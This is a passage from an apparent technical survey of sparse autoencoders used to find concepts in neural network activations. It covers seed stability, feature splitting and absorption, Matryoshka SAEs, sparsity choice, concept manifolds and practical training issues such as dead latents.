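The SAE learns the weights w and the small correction λ_j, and a limit δ on the length of λ_j keeps the atom close to the hull. The rest of the SAE, such as a TopK encoder, can stay the same.

On DINOv2, with four runs per method, the average cosine between matched atoms was 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The two methods explained 89.3% and 89.5% of the variance. Fel and colleagues attributed the higher cosine to the geometric constraint.

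Brzozowski and Chung challenged this explanation. In the published method, each atom starts with all its weight on one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so two runs begin with identical dictionaries. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not share a starting point. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Because fixing the starting point can produce stability, only stabilisation suggests that the data determine the result.

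In one experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens, with 4,096 latents and k = 20, and tracked the distance between two dictionaries. They measured distance as 1 minus the nearest-neighbour cosine, averaged over the atoms. Archetypal runs with the shared start stayed about zero apart throughout. When the weights and corrections were randomised at the start, the archetypal runs began 0.88 apart and ended 0.35 apart. Plain TopK runs from random starts ended only 0.17 apart, so the archetypal constraint had slowed convergence.

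A second experiment took the method apart. It measured the average distance after Hungarian matching, where lower means more agreement, in both DINOv2 and Pythia-160M:

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| TopK, started from the shared cluster centres | 0.07 | 0.11 |

An ordinary TopK SAE initialised at the cluster centres agreed with its rerun better than the archetypal SAE did. With its constraint switched off, the archetypal SAE is the same model as this TopK SAE, and it gave exactly the same numbers. The constraint also hurt reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the archetypal SAE explained 76% of the variance, compared with 91% for the TopK SAE from the same start.

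Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate objection to the measure itself. Cosine similarity depends on the angle seen from the origin. If the average activation lies far from the origin, atoms near the data all point roughly towards it, so their cosine similarity is high whatever concepts they represent. Before centring, the average cosine similarity between two cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2. After centring, both averages were about zero. The *Archetypal SAE* paper says the activations were standardised, which would have solved the problem. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook and library, though it may still have been used for the paper's own figures.

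The criticism also has limits. The image experiment used pictures of one class, rabbits, while Fel and colleagues had used all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images. The language experiment covered one layer of one small model. The critics did not tune the settings, and longer training might change the ranking. Their random start also differs from the published method and may account for some of the slow convergence. They leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability.

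The evidence is still enough to reject the original explanation, because the control experiment on DINOv2 produced even higher agreement without the constraint. Starting from fixed cluster centres is still sensible for an analyst who wants to retrain an SAE on the same data without relabelling everything. But the resulting agreement is no more evidence for the concepts than agreement between two runs with the same seed.

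### Aligned training

The same two researchers have an alternative remedy that constrains the encoder. In an ordinary SAE, nothing ties a latent's encoder row to its atom. Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) defines a latent's alignment score as the inner product of the two. In trained SAEs of several designs, the scores cluster near 1 for many latents and near 0 for a substantial fraction.

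A score of 1 means that if an activation consists of one unit of the latent's atom, the encoder row gives a pre-activation of 1, before any bias, which is the coefficient needed to rebuild the activation. A latent with a score near 0 barely responds to its own atom. Latents with higher scores were also more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

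Aligned training forces the score to be 1 for every latent. The SAE learns a free vector a_j in place of the encoder row and computes the row as

w_j = a_j + (1 − a_j·d_j) d_j / ‖d_j‖²

For example, if the atom for "French law" is (0.71, 0.71) and the free vector is (1, 0), their inner product is 0.71. The formula then adds 0.29 times the atom to the free vector, giving the encoder row (1.21, 0.21), whose inner product with the atom is 1. The row can still differ from the atom in any direction perpendicular to it. This constraint is looser than requiring the encoder rows to equal the atoms, which worsened reconstruction in the same experiments.

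The researchers compared reruns of TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The aligned SAEs agreed with each other more than ordinary ones did, and the gap opened early in training. They show the gap only in a graph and don't give a number for its size. Reconstruction also improved at matched sparsity levels.

The paper attributes the gain to the constraint, which it says removes a freedom that lets different seeds diverge. But aligned training also leaves almost no dead latents, and the measure averages over all latents, so some of the gain could come from having fewer latents that never learned anything rather than from closer agreement among the rest. Comparing only the live latents would settle this. The experiments cover two small language models, and the paper notes that the benefits may not carry over to larger ones.

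### False concepts or several valid descriptions?

An orphan latent could be a mistake, or it could be a real concept that the other run missed. To investigate, Paulo and Belrose scored how well a written description of each latent predicted which texts activated it. Latents that more runs shared had better scores on average, so some orphans are probably noise. But many orphans scored well. One that scored 0.87 out of 1 responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine between their atoms was only 0.10. The first latent represents a real concept, but an analyst who had trained only the second SAE would have had no latent that closely matched it.

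Artificial data show this more precisely because the true concepts are known. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 concepts. The best-matching latents recovered the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Each run had found the concepts but filled its spare latents differently. Two runs can therefore disagree even when each has learned a nearly correct bank, although an analyst with a single run could not tell which latents were spare.

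Two runs can also learn different directions that cover the same space. For example, if coefficients may be negative, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the plane as well as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 do, but no atom in one pair has a cosine above 0.71 with any in the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Gerasimov and colleagues that found something similar in trained SAEs. The latents that changed with the seed clustered in a few small subspaces that stayed the same from run to run. These latents also contributed little to reconstruction or to the network's predictions.

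We cannot tell which axes are right from reconstruction quality alone. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on five million reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 2% of its latents had a close counterpart in the larger run. With 50 million, the share was 29%. Because the share rose with more data, some of the disagreement between SAEs must come from latents that are not fully trained.

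By contrast, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a correct bank. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary, that the sparse codes are recoverable, and that the data contain every combination of K atoms in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that under these conditions no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the activations with shorter codes, and that any smaller dictionary needs codes at least twice as long for some inputs. So if sparse building blocks exist, they are not one of many equally economical choices.

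Peng and colleagues reconcile this with the unstable results by arguing that an SAE with too few latents can recover only the most common atoms, so its rarer latents need not correspond to real ones. That fits Song and colleagues' finding that frequently active latents agree best. But the theorem assumes exact reconstruction, while the TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues missed about 17% of the activations' squared length. It also allows dictionaries to differ if they have more than the true number of atoms, which nobody knows for a language model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could itself be a reason to doubt the assumption that the building blocks exist.

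Stability doesn't prove correctness either. PCA returns the same two atoms every time on the six activations used earlier, but neither isolates a concept. The archetypal experiments showed that runs can also agree because they share a starting point. If runs with independent random starts find the same latent, the match is probably not due to chance, but the latent may still reflect a regularity in the text that the network doesn't use.

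Current results favour treating an SAE's bank as one of several usable descriptions, in which some latents recur across runs and the rest depend on the run. Barez and colleagues recommend this reading and ask researchers to report agreement across seeds alongside reconstruction error. They also propose three tests that need only one run. Removing a latent should remove its concept from the network's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and neither change should affect other concepts. Appearing in every run does not guarantee that a latent will pass these tests, and an orphan such as the one for Supreme Court citations could pass all three.

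## What changes when the dictionary size, the sparsity or the data change?

Besides the random seed, an analyst building a concept bank chooses how many atoms to learn, how many may be active at once and which texts to train on. Rocchi and colleagues warn that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can give very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. Some change is welcome, because a larger bank should contain more concepts. Change becomes a problem when a concept in the smaller bank disappears from the larger one, or keeps its label but no longer covers all its cases.

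### More atoms

As an SAE gets more latents, several narrow latents often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. In an early example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting eventually stopped, a large enough SAE would give a final list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its concepts breaks down into smaller ones). Disagreement between seeds already counts against uniqueness, and the paper tests completeness and atomicity.

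One test of completeness used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now added to the reconstruction twice. Latents that lowered the error mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest.

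One of the new latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE had therefore failed to capture some information, rather than just representing it more coarsely.

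Larger SAEs also contained compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A bank of six latents can describe a blue square by activating two of them, "blue" and "square". A bank of nine can have one latent for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger bank gives shorter codes but adds no new concepts. This is the "French law" problem again, and larger SAEs have more room for such compounds.

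Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE described each of these atoms as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE similar in size to the meta-SAE.

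This is good evidence that many atoms in a large bank share components, but weaker evidence that they are only compounds, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms' directions. The "Einstein" atom could still contain a part specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size suits every purpose and that analysts should try several. They studied two language models, with SAEs smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

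Peng and colleagues, whose theory of atomic features predicts that a correct bank exists, found more continuity between sizes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, at all five larger sizes. The largest SAE for one of the models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, contained both general and specific concepts, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

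The two results are compatible because the stitching experiment tests whether a large bank has concepts that a small one lacks, while the matching experiment tests whether a small bank's concepts survive in larger ones. An analyst who moves to a larger SAE can expect to keep many atoms and gain others. However, embedding models don't write text, and 4,096 latents is barely over-complete for Gemini's 3,072 dimensions and not over-complete for the other model's 4,096.

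### Absorption

Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents are easy to find. In one SAE, for example, the concept "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, and an analyst can use both. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a worse form, which they called absorption. A general latent still seems to represent the concept, but it doesn't activate on some cases because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead.

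The sparsity rule rewards absorption whenever one concept implies another. Let p be the atom for a general concept, such as "starts with S", and c the atom for a specific one, such as the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Every activation that contains c also contains p, so the network produces p alone or p + c, but never c alone. There are two ways to rebuild p + c exactly:

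| Atoms used for p + c | Coefficients | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (p + c)/√2 | √2 | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged atom has a smaller penalty by either measure. The general latent is still needed for p alone, but it must now be inactive when c is present. An encoder row of p − c does this, because its inner product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The latent's atom is still p, and the latent is still active on most words that start with S, so its label looks correct.

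Training can also reach this solution gradually. Suppose the specific atom contains a fraction t of the general direction, so that it points along c + tp. Rebuilding p + c then takes a coefficient of √(1 + t²) for the specific atom and 1 − t for the general one, and the L1 cost is

1 − t + √(1 + t²)

This falls steadily from 2 at t = 0 to 1.41 at t = 1 with no change in the reconstruction, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the value falls further, to 1, because the merged atom can be longer than 1 and so needs a smaller coefficient. Fixing the atoms' length reduces the incentive for absorption but does not remove it.

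Training a TopK SAE can favor absorption even without an L1 penalty, because absorption frees one of the k active latents to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with 12 concepts, one of which implied another. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 showed clear absorption. Their settings made an average of 2.14 concepts active at a time, so the SAE had slightly too few active latents to give each active concept its own latent.

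The derivation assumes that the two concepts always occur at the same strength. If their strengths vary separately, a merged atom with fixed proportions cannot fit every case. In an experiment where the general concept's strength varied, its latent was still active alongside the specific one, but only at 0.22 when the true strength was 1, and it was inactive when the true strength fell to 0.75. Absorption was also weaker when the specific concept sometimes occurred alone. When this was true of 5% of the specific concept's occurrences, the general latent's coefficient was 0.67 when both concepts were present, compared with 1 when only the general concept was present.

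### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and collected its activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. They compared each probe with the best-matching latent in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model.

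No SAE matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it is active). Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

A latent can lose recall when a more specific latent is active in its place. One SAE had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. In a test prompt with several S-words, it was active on all of them except "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

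Two interventions showed that the network used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the network's preference for the letter S, far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" atom, the same intervention had no significant effect. The general concept had therefore moved into the specific latent.

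To measure how often absorption happens, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter was active. A word counted only if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer and had a component along the probe's direction. They divided this count by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones. It also occurred in SAEs with an L1 penalty trained on two other small models, and in TopK SAEs trained on one of those models.

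The absorption rate probably understates the problem, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the network has moved the letter information to another token. However, spelling is an extreme case, because a word always determines its first letter, whereas most concepts are related more loosely. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later design for hierarchical concepts, still uses the first-letter task to measure both splitting and absorption, so much of the evidence on remedies also comes from spelling.

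The practical danger for a concept bank is a latent whose label is nearly right, because someone who checks the texts on which the latent is most active will see only correct examples and not the cases it misses. Such a label may be acceptable for describing a text, but not for catching every instance of a behaviour such as deception.

### Matryoshka SAEs

One response is to change the loss so that absorption carries a cost. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by training nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The analyst chooses sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, and for each size mᵢ the SAE must also rebuild the activation from its first mᵢ latents alone:

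x̂ᵢ = D₁z₁ + … + Dₘᵢzₘᵢ + b

Here Dⱼ is the j-th atom and zⱼ its coefficient. Training minimises the errors of all these reconstructions together. Because the first group has few atoms and must reconstruct the whole input by itself, it tends to learn common, general concepts, and later latents add detail.

The atoms p and c show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for p is in the first group and the one for c comes later. On the activation p + c, the first group reconstructs p if its latent is active, leaving a squared error of 1. If c's latent has absorbed p, the first group reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs p + c exactly in both cases, so ordinary SAE training favours absorption because it is sparser. Matryoshka training also penalizes the extra error in the first group.

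This protection works only if the two latents fall on different sides of a boundary. If both are in the first group, absorption adds no error there. The Matryoshka paper therefore also describes a variant in which the group sizes change at random from batch to batch, so that any two latents have some chance of being separated.

The design also introduces its own distortion. In the first group, one latent must represent both p and p + c. If the two are equally common, the single atom with the smallest error leans 32 degrees from p towards c. Reducing the error of the full reconstruction moves this atom back towards p, because otherwise c would appear in the reconstructions of texts that don't contain it, but some of c may remain in the general atom. This could help explain the earlier result in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, where a Matryoshka SAE separated general from specific concepts but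 distorted the relations among the specific ones.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises evidence that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be the best or close to the best at predicting a known concept from a few latents, removing a chosen concept and removing misleading correlations. Their performance also holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. But the paper notes that nothing ensures that they learn the same concepts in different runs or at different sparsity levels. A Matryoshka SAE also can't achieve a lower full reconstruction error than the best possible ordinary SAE of the same size, because its dictionary comes from the same set of possible dictionaries but has to meet additional requirements.

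### Too few or too many active latents

Absorption suggests that a sparser code is not always better. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) go further, arguing that L0 has a correct value for a given network and dataset. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at each level of sparsity. According to the paper, an SAE with too low an L0 mixes concepts that tend to occur together, and one with too high an L0 learns other solutions that also mix concepts.

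A two-dimensional example shows both failures. Let (1, 0) stand for "French" and (0, 1) for "law", and suppose the network has no separate concept of French law. A third of the activations are (1, 0), a third are (0, 1) and a third are their sum, (1, 1). The SAE has two latents, so the correct bank is (1, 0) and (0, 1), with an average of 4/3 latents active per activation.

If the analyst allows only one active latent, the correct atoms have an average squared error of 0.33, because they lose half of every activation that contains both concepts. The atoms (1, 0) and (0.53, 0.85) have an error of only 0.13. The first still represents "French", but the second mixes "law" and "French" and is used to reconstruct both law alone and French law. Better training would not recover the correct atoms, because the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

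If the analyst instead allows two active latents for every activation, infinitely many pairs of atoms rebuild the data exactly, as with semi-NMF, and sparsity no longer helps to choose between them. With an average of 4/3 active latents per activation, only the correct pair rebuilds all the activations exactly with non-negative coefficients. So a lower error at a given L0 does not by itself show that one SAE has better concepts than another.

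Chanin and Garriga-Alonso developed a measure to help find the right L0. It gave the correct value on artificial data, and in SAEs for language models it gave the same L0 at which small groups of latents best predicted known concepts. The agreement on language models is indirect support, because nobody knows the true number of active concepts in those models. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

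The experiments on embedding models support the same diagnosis from another direction. Peng and colleagues followed the concept "starts with a" through SAEs of different sizes for gemini-embedding-2. For each size they took the latent that best matched the concept and measured how many of its cases it caught:

| Latents in the SAE | Cases starting "ab" | Cases starting "ap" | Cases starting "as" |
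|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general concept nearly vanished at the middle dictionary size and returned at a larger one. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents the SAE has available for a family of concepts, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, it learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat" but has no latent that covers all pets, which an analyst sees as splitting. With three, it can learn each concept separately.

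The larger SAEs in this comparison also had more active latents, up to 128 instead of 32. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the drop disappeared. They therefore suspect that splitting comes mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. This may also apply to the GPT-2 SAEs used for stitching, where L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the number of latents grew 128-fold.

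*A is for Absorption* concludes, less hopefully, that changing the dictionary size or sparsity is not enough to solve absorption. In its toy model, the general and specific concepts always have the same strength, so one atom can replace both exactly. The theorem by Peng and colleagues instead assumes that their strengths vary and that the specific concept can be the stronger one. A merged atom would then add too much of the general concept, and non-negative coefficients could not subtract the excess. A first-letter test on a text generator's SAEs with both more latents and a higher L0 would help to show which assumption fits that generator.

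### Different training data

An SAE learns its atoms from the text it is trained on, so some atoms may reflect that text more than the network. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five datasets: a full mixture, the part built from Wikipedia, the part built from other sources, and two random parts. Depending on the pair of dictionaries compared, 26% to 59% of the atoms matched, meaning they had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Concepts that appeared often in both datasets were more likely to match.

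PCA did much worse on the same test. At most 15% of its directions matched between two datasets, and the median was 1%. Across random seeds, by contrast, PCA is more stable than an SAE because it returns the same atoms every time. The test puts PCA at a disadvantage because it includes every component. Components with little variance can rotate freely among themselves after a small change in the data, even if the few leading directions stay the same.

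Differences in the data don't explain all of the missing matches between SAEs, because even SAEs trained on the same text fail to match completely. The experiment does show that a sizeable share of the atoms is not specific to one dataset. An analyst who trains an SAE on Wikipedia and then uses it to explain legal contracts can expect some of the bank to carry over, but should also expect contracts to contain concepts that have no atom in the bank.

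### Small changes in the input

A fixed SAE can also change its explanation when the activation hardly changes. With the atoms "French", "law" and "French law" and a TopK encoder with k = 1, the activation (1, 0.41) gives pre-activations of 1 for "French" and 0.997 for "French law", so only "French" is active. At (1, 0.42), the pre-activation for "French law" rises to 1.004, and "French law" replaces "French". This change of 0.01 in the activation moves the reconstruction from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

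The size of the jump depends on the activation function. A ReLU coefficient rises continuously from zero, so a latent that has just switched on contributes almost nothing. A JumpReLU coefficient jumps from zero to its threshold. In a TopK SAE, one latent can replace another when their strengths are equal, however large that strength is.

The restricted isometry property limits this kind of instability as well. For two activations a distance η apart, the earlier bound on the difference between two codes becomes

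(η + 2ε)/√(1 − δ)

Similar inputs therefore get similar codes if the reconstruction is accurate and the atoms don't overlap too much. Neither condition holds in the example, because "French" and "French law" overlap strongly and a single active latent leaves a large error. Real SAEs also have substantial reconstruction errors, so the guarantee is weak for them.

The experiments on size, sparsity and data don't show how often such switches occur in real text, because they change the SAE and keep the input fixed. The closest case is the first-letter test, where replacing another S-word with "short" leaves the first letter unchanged but turns off the latent that appears to represent it. A direct test would reword a sentence without changing its meaning and measure how many of the important latents stay active.

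### Concepts that do not fit one atom

Even the right dictionary size, sparsity and data would not help if a concept has the wrong shape for the SAE. Hindupur and colleagues derived the assumptions behind each activation function and point out that real concepts may break them. For example, there is evidence that networks store truth along a single direction but the days of the week as a circle in a plane. They designed an SAE called SpaDE for concepts that cannot be separated by a flat boundary or that differ in their number of dimensions, and report that it found concepts the other SAEs missed.

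A two-dimensional concept that varies continuously, such as position on a circle, can need many more atoms when the code is sparser. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, with at most two active at a time. If only one can be active, keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, about ten times as many, and each represents only a short stretch of the circle.

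*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces, possibly with more than two dimensions, in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers wrote sentences from templates in which only one thing varied, such as the day, the year, the temperature or a colour. PCA showed that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Curves are expected when sentences vary along a single scale, but the network also appears to use them. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the related words changed smoothly.

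They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms rebuilds the whole shape, like the three atoms for the circle.
- In shattering, different atoms cover different parts and are rarely active together, like the 32 atoms.
- In dilution, many overlapping atoms are active at once, and no small group accounts for the shape.

On artificial data with known shapes, the SAE captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, it shattered them, and with more, it diluted them. The Llama results come from ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 64, 128 or 256 active latents that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, the best reconstruction of a shape took far more atoms than the shape has dimensions, so these SAEs diluted the shapes. For example, some of the atoms for years responded to the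 last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well and still provide a poor set of concepts. The full code preserves the circle of weekdays, but no single label describes it. This is another form of the giraffe objection. If one continuous concept takes up dozens of atoms, the number of latents in use also overstates how many separate concepts the network has.

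Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts could also explain part of the disagreement between training runs, because there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into stretches. Two SAEs might then share few atoms but represent the same circle, which would be visible only by comparing groups of atoms rather than single atoms.

Finding the groups is difficult because atoms for different parts of a shape need not point in similar directions. Grouping them by cosine similarity therefore failed in the researchers' tests. Grouping them by how strongly one atom's activity predicts that another will be active or inactive worked better. On a BatchTopK SAE, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. They still call the method an unreliable workaround,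 because many atoms respond to several things and blur the groups.

Peng and colleagues instead read the curves as by-products of ordinary atoms. If the strengths of a few atoms vary together in a regular way, the weighted sum of those atoms traces a curve even though each atom is a straight direction. They found small sets of latents that reproduced the curves for dates and colours in their embedding models. Both accounts fit the finding that a group of atoms rebuilds a curve, but they differ on whether each atom in the group means anything by itself, and therefore on whether an analyst should label each atom or only the group.

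## What makes a sparse autoencoder hard to train?

The program for an SAE is short, but training one is hard because most mistakes don't stop the program, and the reconstruction error usually keeps falling despite them. The analyst finds the damage later, for example as thousands of latents that never activate.

Poché and colleagues gave their own recipe in an appendix to *ConSim*. They followed most of the advice in an early SAE paper from Anthropic. Nelson and colleagues used the recipe that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, which has since become a standard. They found that both the quality and the stability of an SAE depend heavily on the recipe. For a text classifier and for Pythia-160M, the two recipes compare as follows:

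| | *ConSim* recipe | Later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One per text, from small datasets | One per token, 512 million in all, none repeated |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 | 40 active latents per token |
| Training | Up to 100,000 steps | 250,000 steps of 2,048 activations |
| Remedy for dead latents | Resampling | Auxiliary loss |

### Choosing a layer and enough data

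An SAE describes a single layer, so the choice of layer limits which concepts it can find. Gao and colleagues used a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 Small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features, but chose one before the layers that specialise in predicting the next token. An analyst who chooses too late a layer will probably notice while labelling, because many latents will do little more than promote particular words.

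Some of the datasets in *ConSim* were too small for the concept methods to give satisfactory results, so the researchers cut each text at its punctuation marks and added the fragments as new texts. This produces more activations but few new concepts. Gong and colleagues also used SAEs to find candidate concepts for their image classifiers, training one on each dataset for 200 passes. Each SAE had four latents for each of the 768 dimensions in CLIP's image vectors, or 3,072 in total, but the aircraft dataset had only 3,334 training images.

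An SAE trained on too little data can memorise its training set, and its error will then be much higher on new activations than on the training activations. But Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that a low error on new activations does not prove that the data are sufficient.

### Storing the activations or streaming them

Each activation from Pythia-160M contains 768 numbers, and a 16-bit number takes up two bytes. Storing all 512 million activations would therefore take

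512,000,000 × 768 × 2 bytes ≈ 786 gigabytes

Nelson and colleagues avoided this with a rolling buffer of 500,000 activations, which takes about 0.77 gigabytes. They drew random batches from it and ran more text through the network whenever the buffer was half empty. A full training run needs about 2,000 refills.

The buffer also shuffles the data. Neighbouring tokens from the same text tend to share a topic and style. If the network reads text in pieces of 64 tokens, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, an unshuffled batch of 2,048 activations covers only 32 pieces, and each training step pulls the dictionary towards the topics of those 32. A buffer of 500,000 activations covers about 7,800 pieces. Training without shuffling may still produce a similar dictionary, but it probably takes longer, and the loss will vary more from batch to batch.

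Streaming saves disk space but costs computation when the analyst trains several SAEs one after another, because the network has to process the text again each time. This can be the larger part of the bill. An SAE with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations has

2 × 768 × 4,096 ≈ 6.3 million weights

Training an SAE takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, which comes to about 38 million operations per token. Running a network takes roughly two per weight, and Pythia-160M has about 85 million weights apart from its vocabulary tables, so producing one activation near its last layer takes about 170 million operations. A graphics card that sustains 30 trillion operations per second would need about an hour for the whole run, most of it to produce the activations. Training several SAEs on the same stream lets them share those activations.

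### Normalisation and starting weights

Squared error gives long activations more weight. If one activation is ten times as long as another and the SAE misses the same fraction of both, the longer one adds 100 times as much to the loss. Gao and colleagues therefore subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates and rescale the result to length 1. They believe one of the main effects is to reduce the influence of the first tokens in each text. Anyone who uses the SAE has to prepare new activations the same way, or the encoder will return the wrong codes without an error message.

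The standard recipe also fixes where training starts:

1. The offset b starts at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them.
2. The atoms start as random directions of length 1.
3. Each latent's encoder row starts out parallel to its atom, so that the latent responds to its own atom from the first step. Afterwards the two can drift apart.

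The third choice substantially lowered the reconstruction error in tests on GPT-2 Small and was one of the two main reasons few latents died. For some networks, the first choice determines whether most of the bank ever works, though some later recipes leave it out.

### Latents that are dead before training begins

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many different networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. The cause was the average activation, μ. With the offset at zero, a latent with encoder row w has the pre-activation

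w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second varies. Suppose one coordinate is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation every time, so the latent is active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent is never active.

The severity of the problem depends on γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. From the assumption that the varying term follows a bell curve, Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents that start out dead. For a test on 100,000 activations, the share whose pre-activation is negative every time is

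Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. At γ = 1 this is about one latent in 100,000, at γ = 5 it is 20%, and for very large γ it approaches 50%. TopK adds a second hurdle, because a latent with a positive pre-activation can still lose to the same few winners on every input. With 8,192 latents, of which 64 may be active, their approximate formula for TopK gives 94% dead at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were in fact dead at the start.

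Training revives only some of the dead latents. On artificial data, those that lost the competition usually revived within about 200,000 steps, as the winners shrank. Those with negative pre-activations revived only after the offset b had learned the average activation. When γ was 30 or more, b had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to that average after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead.

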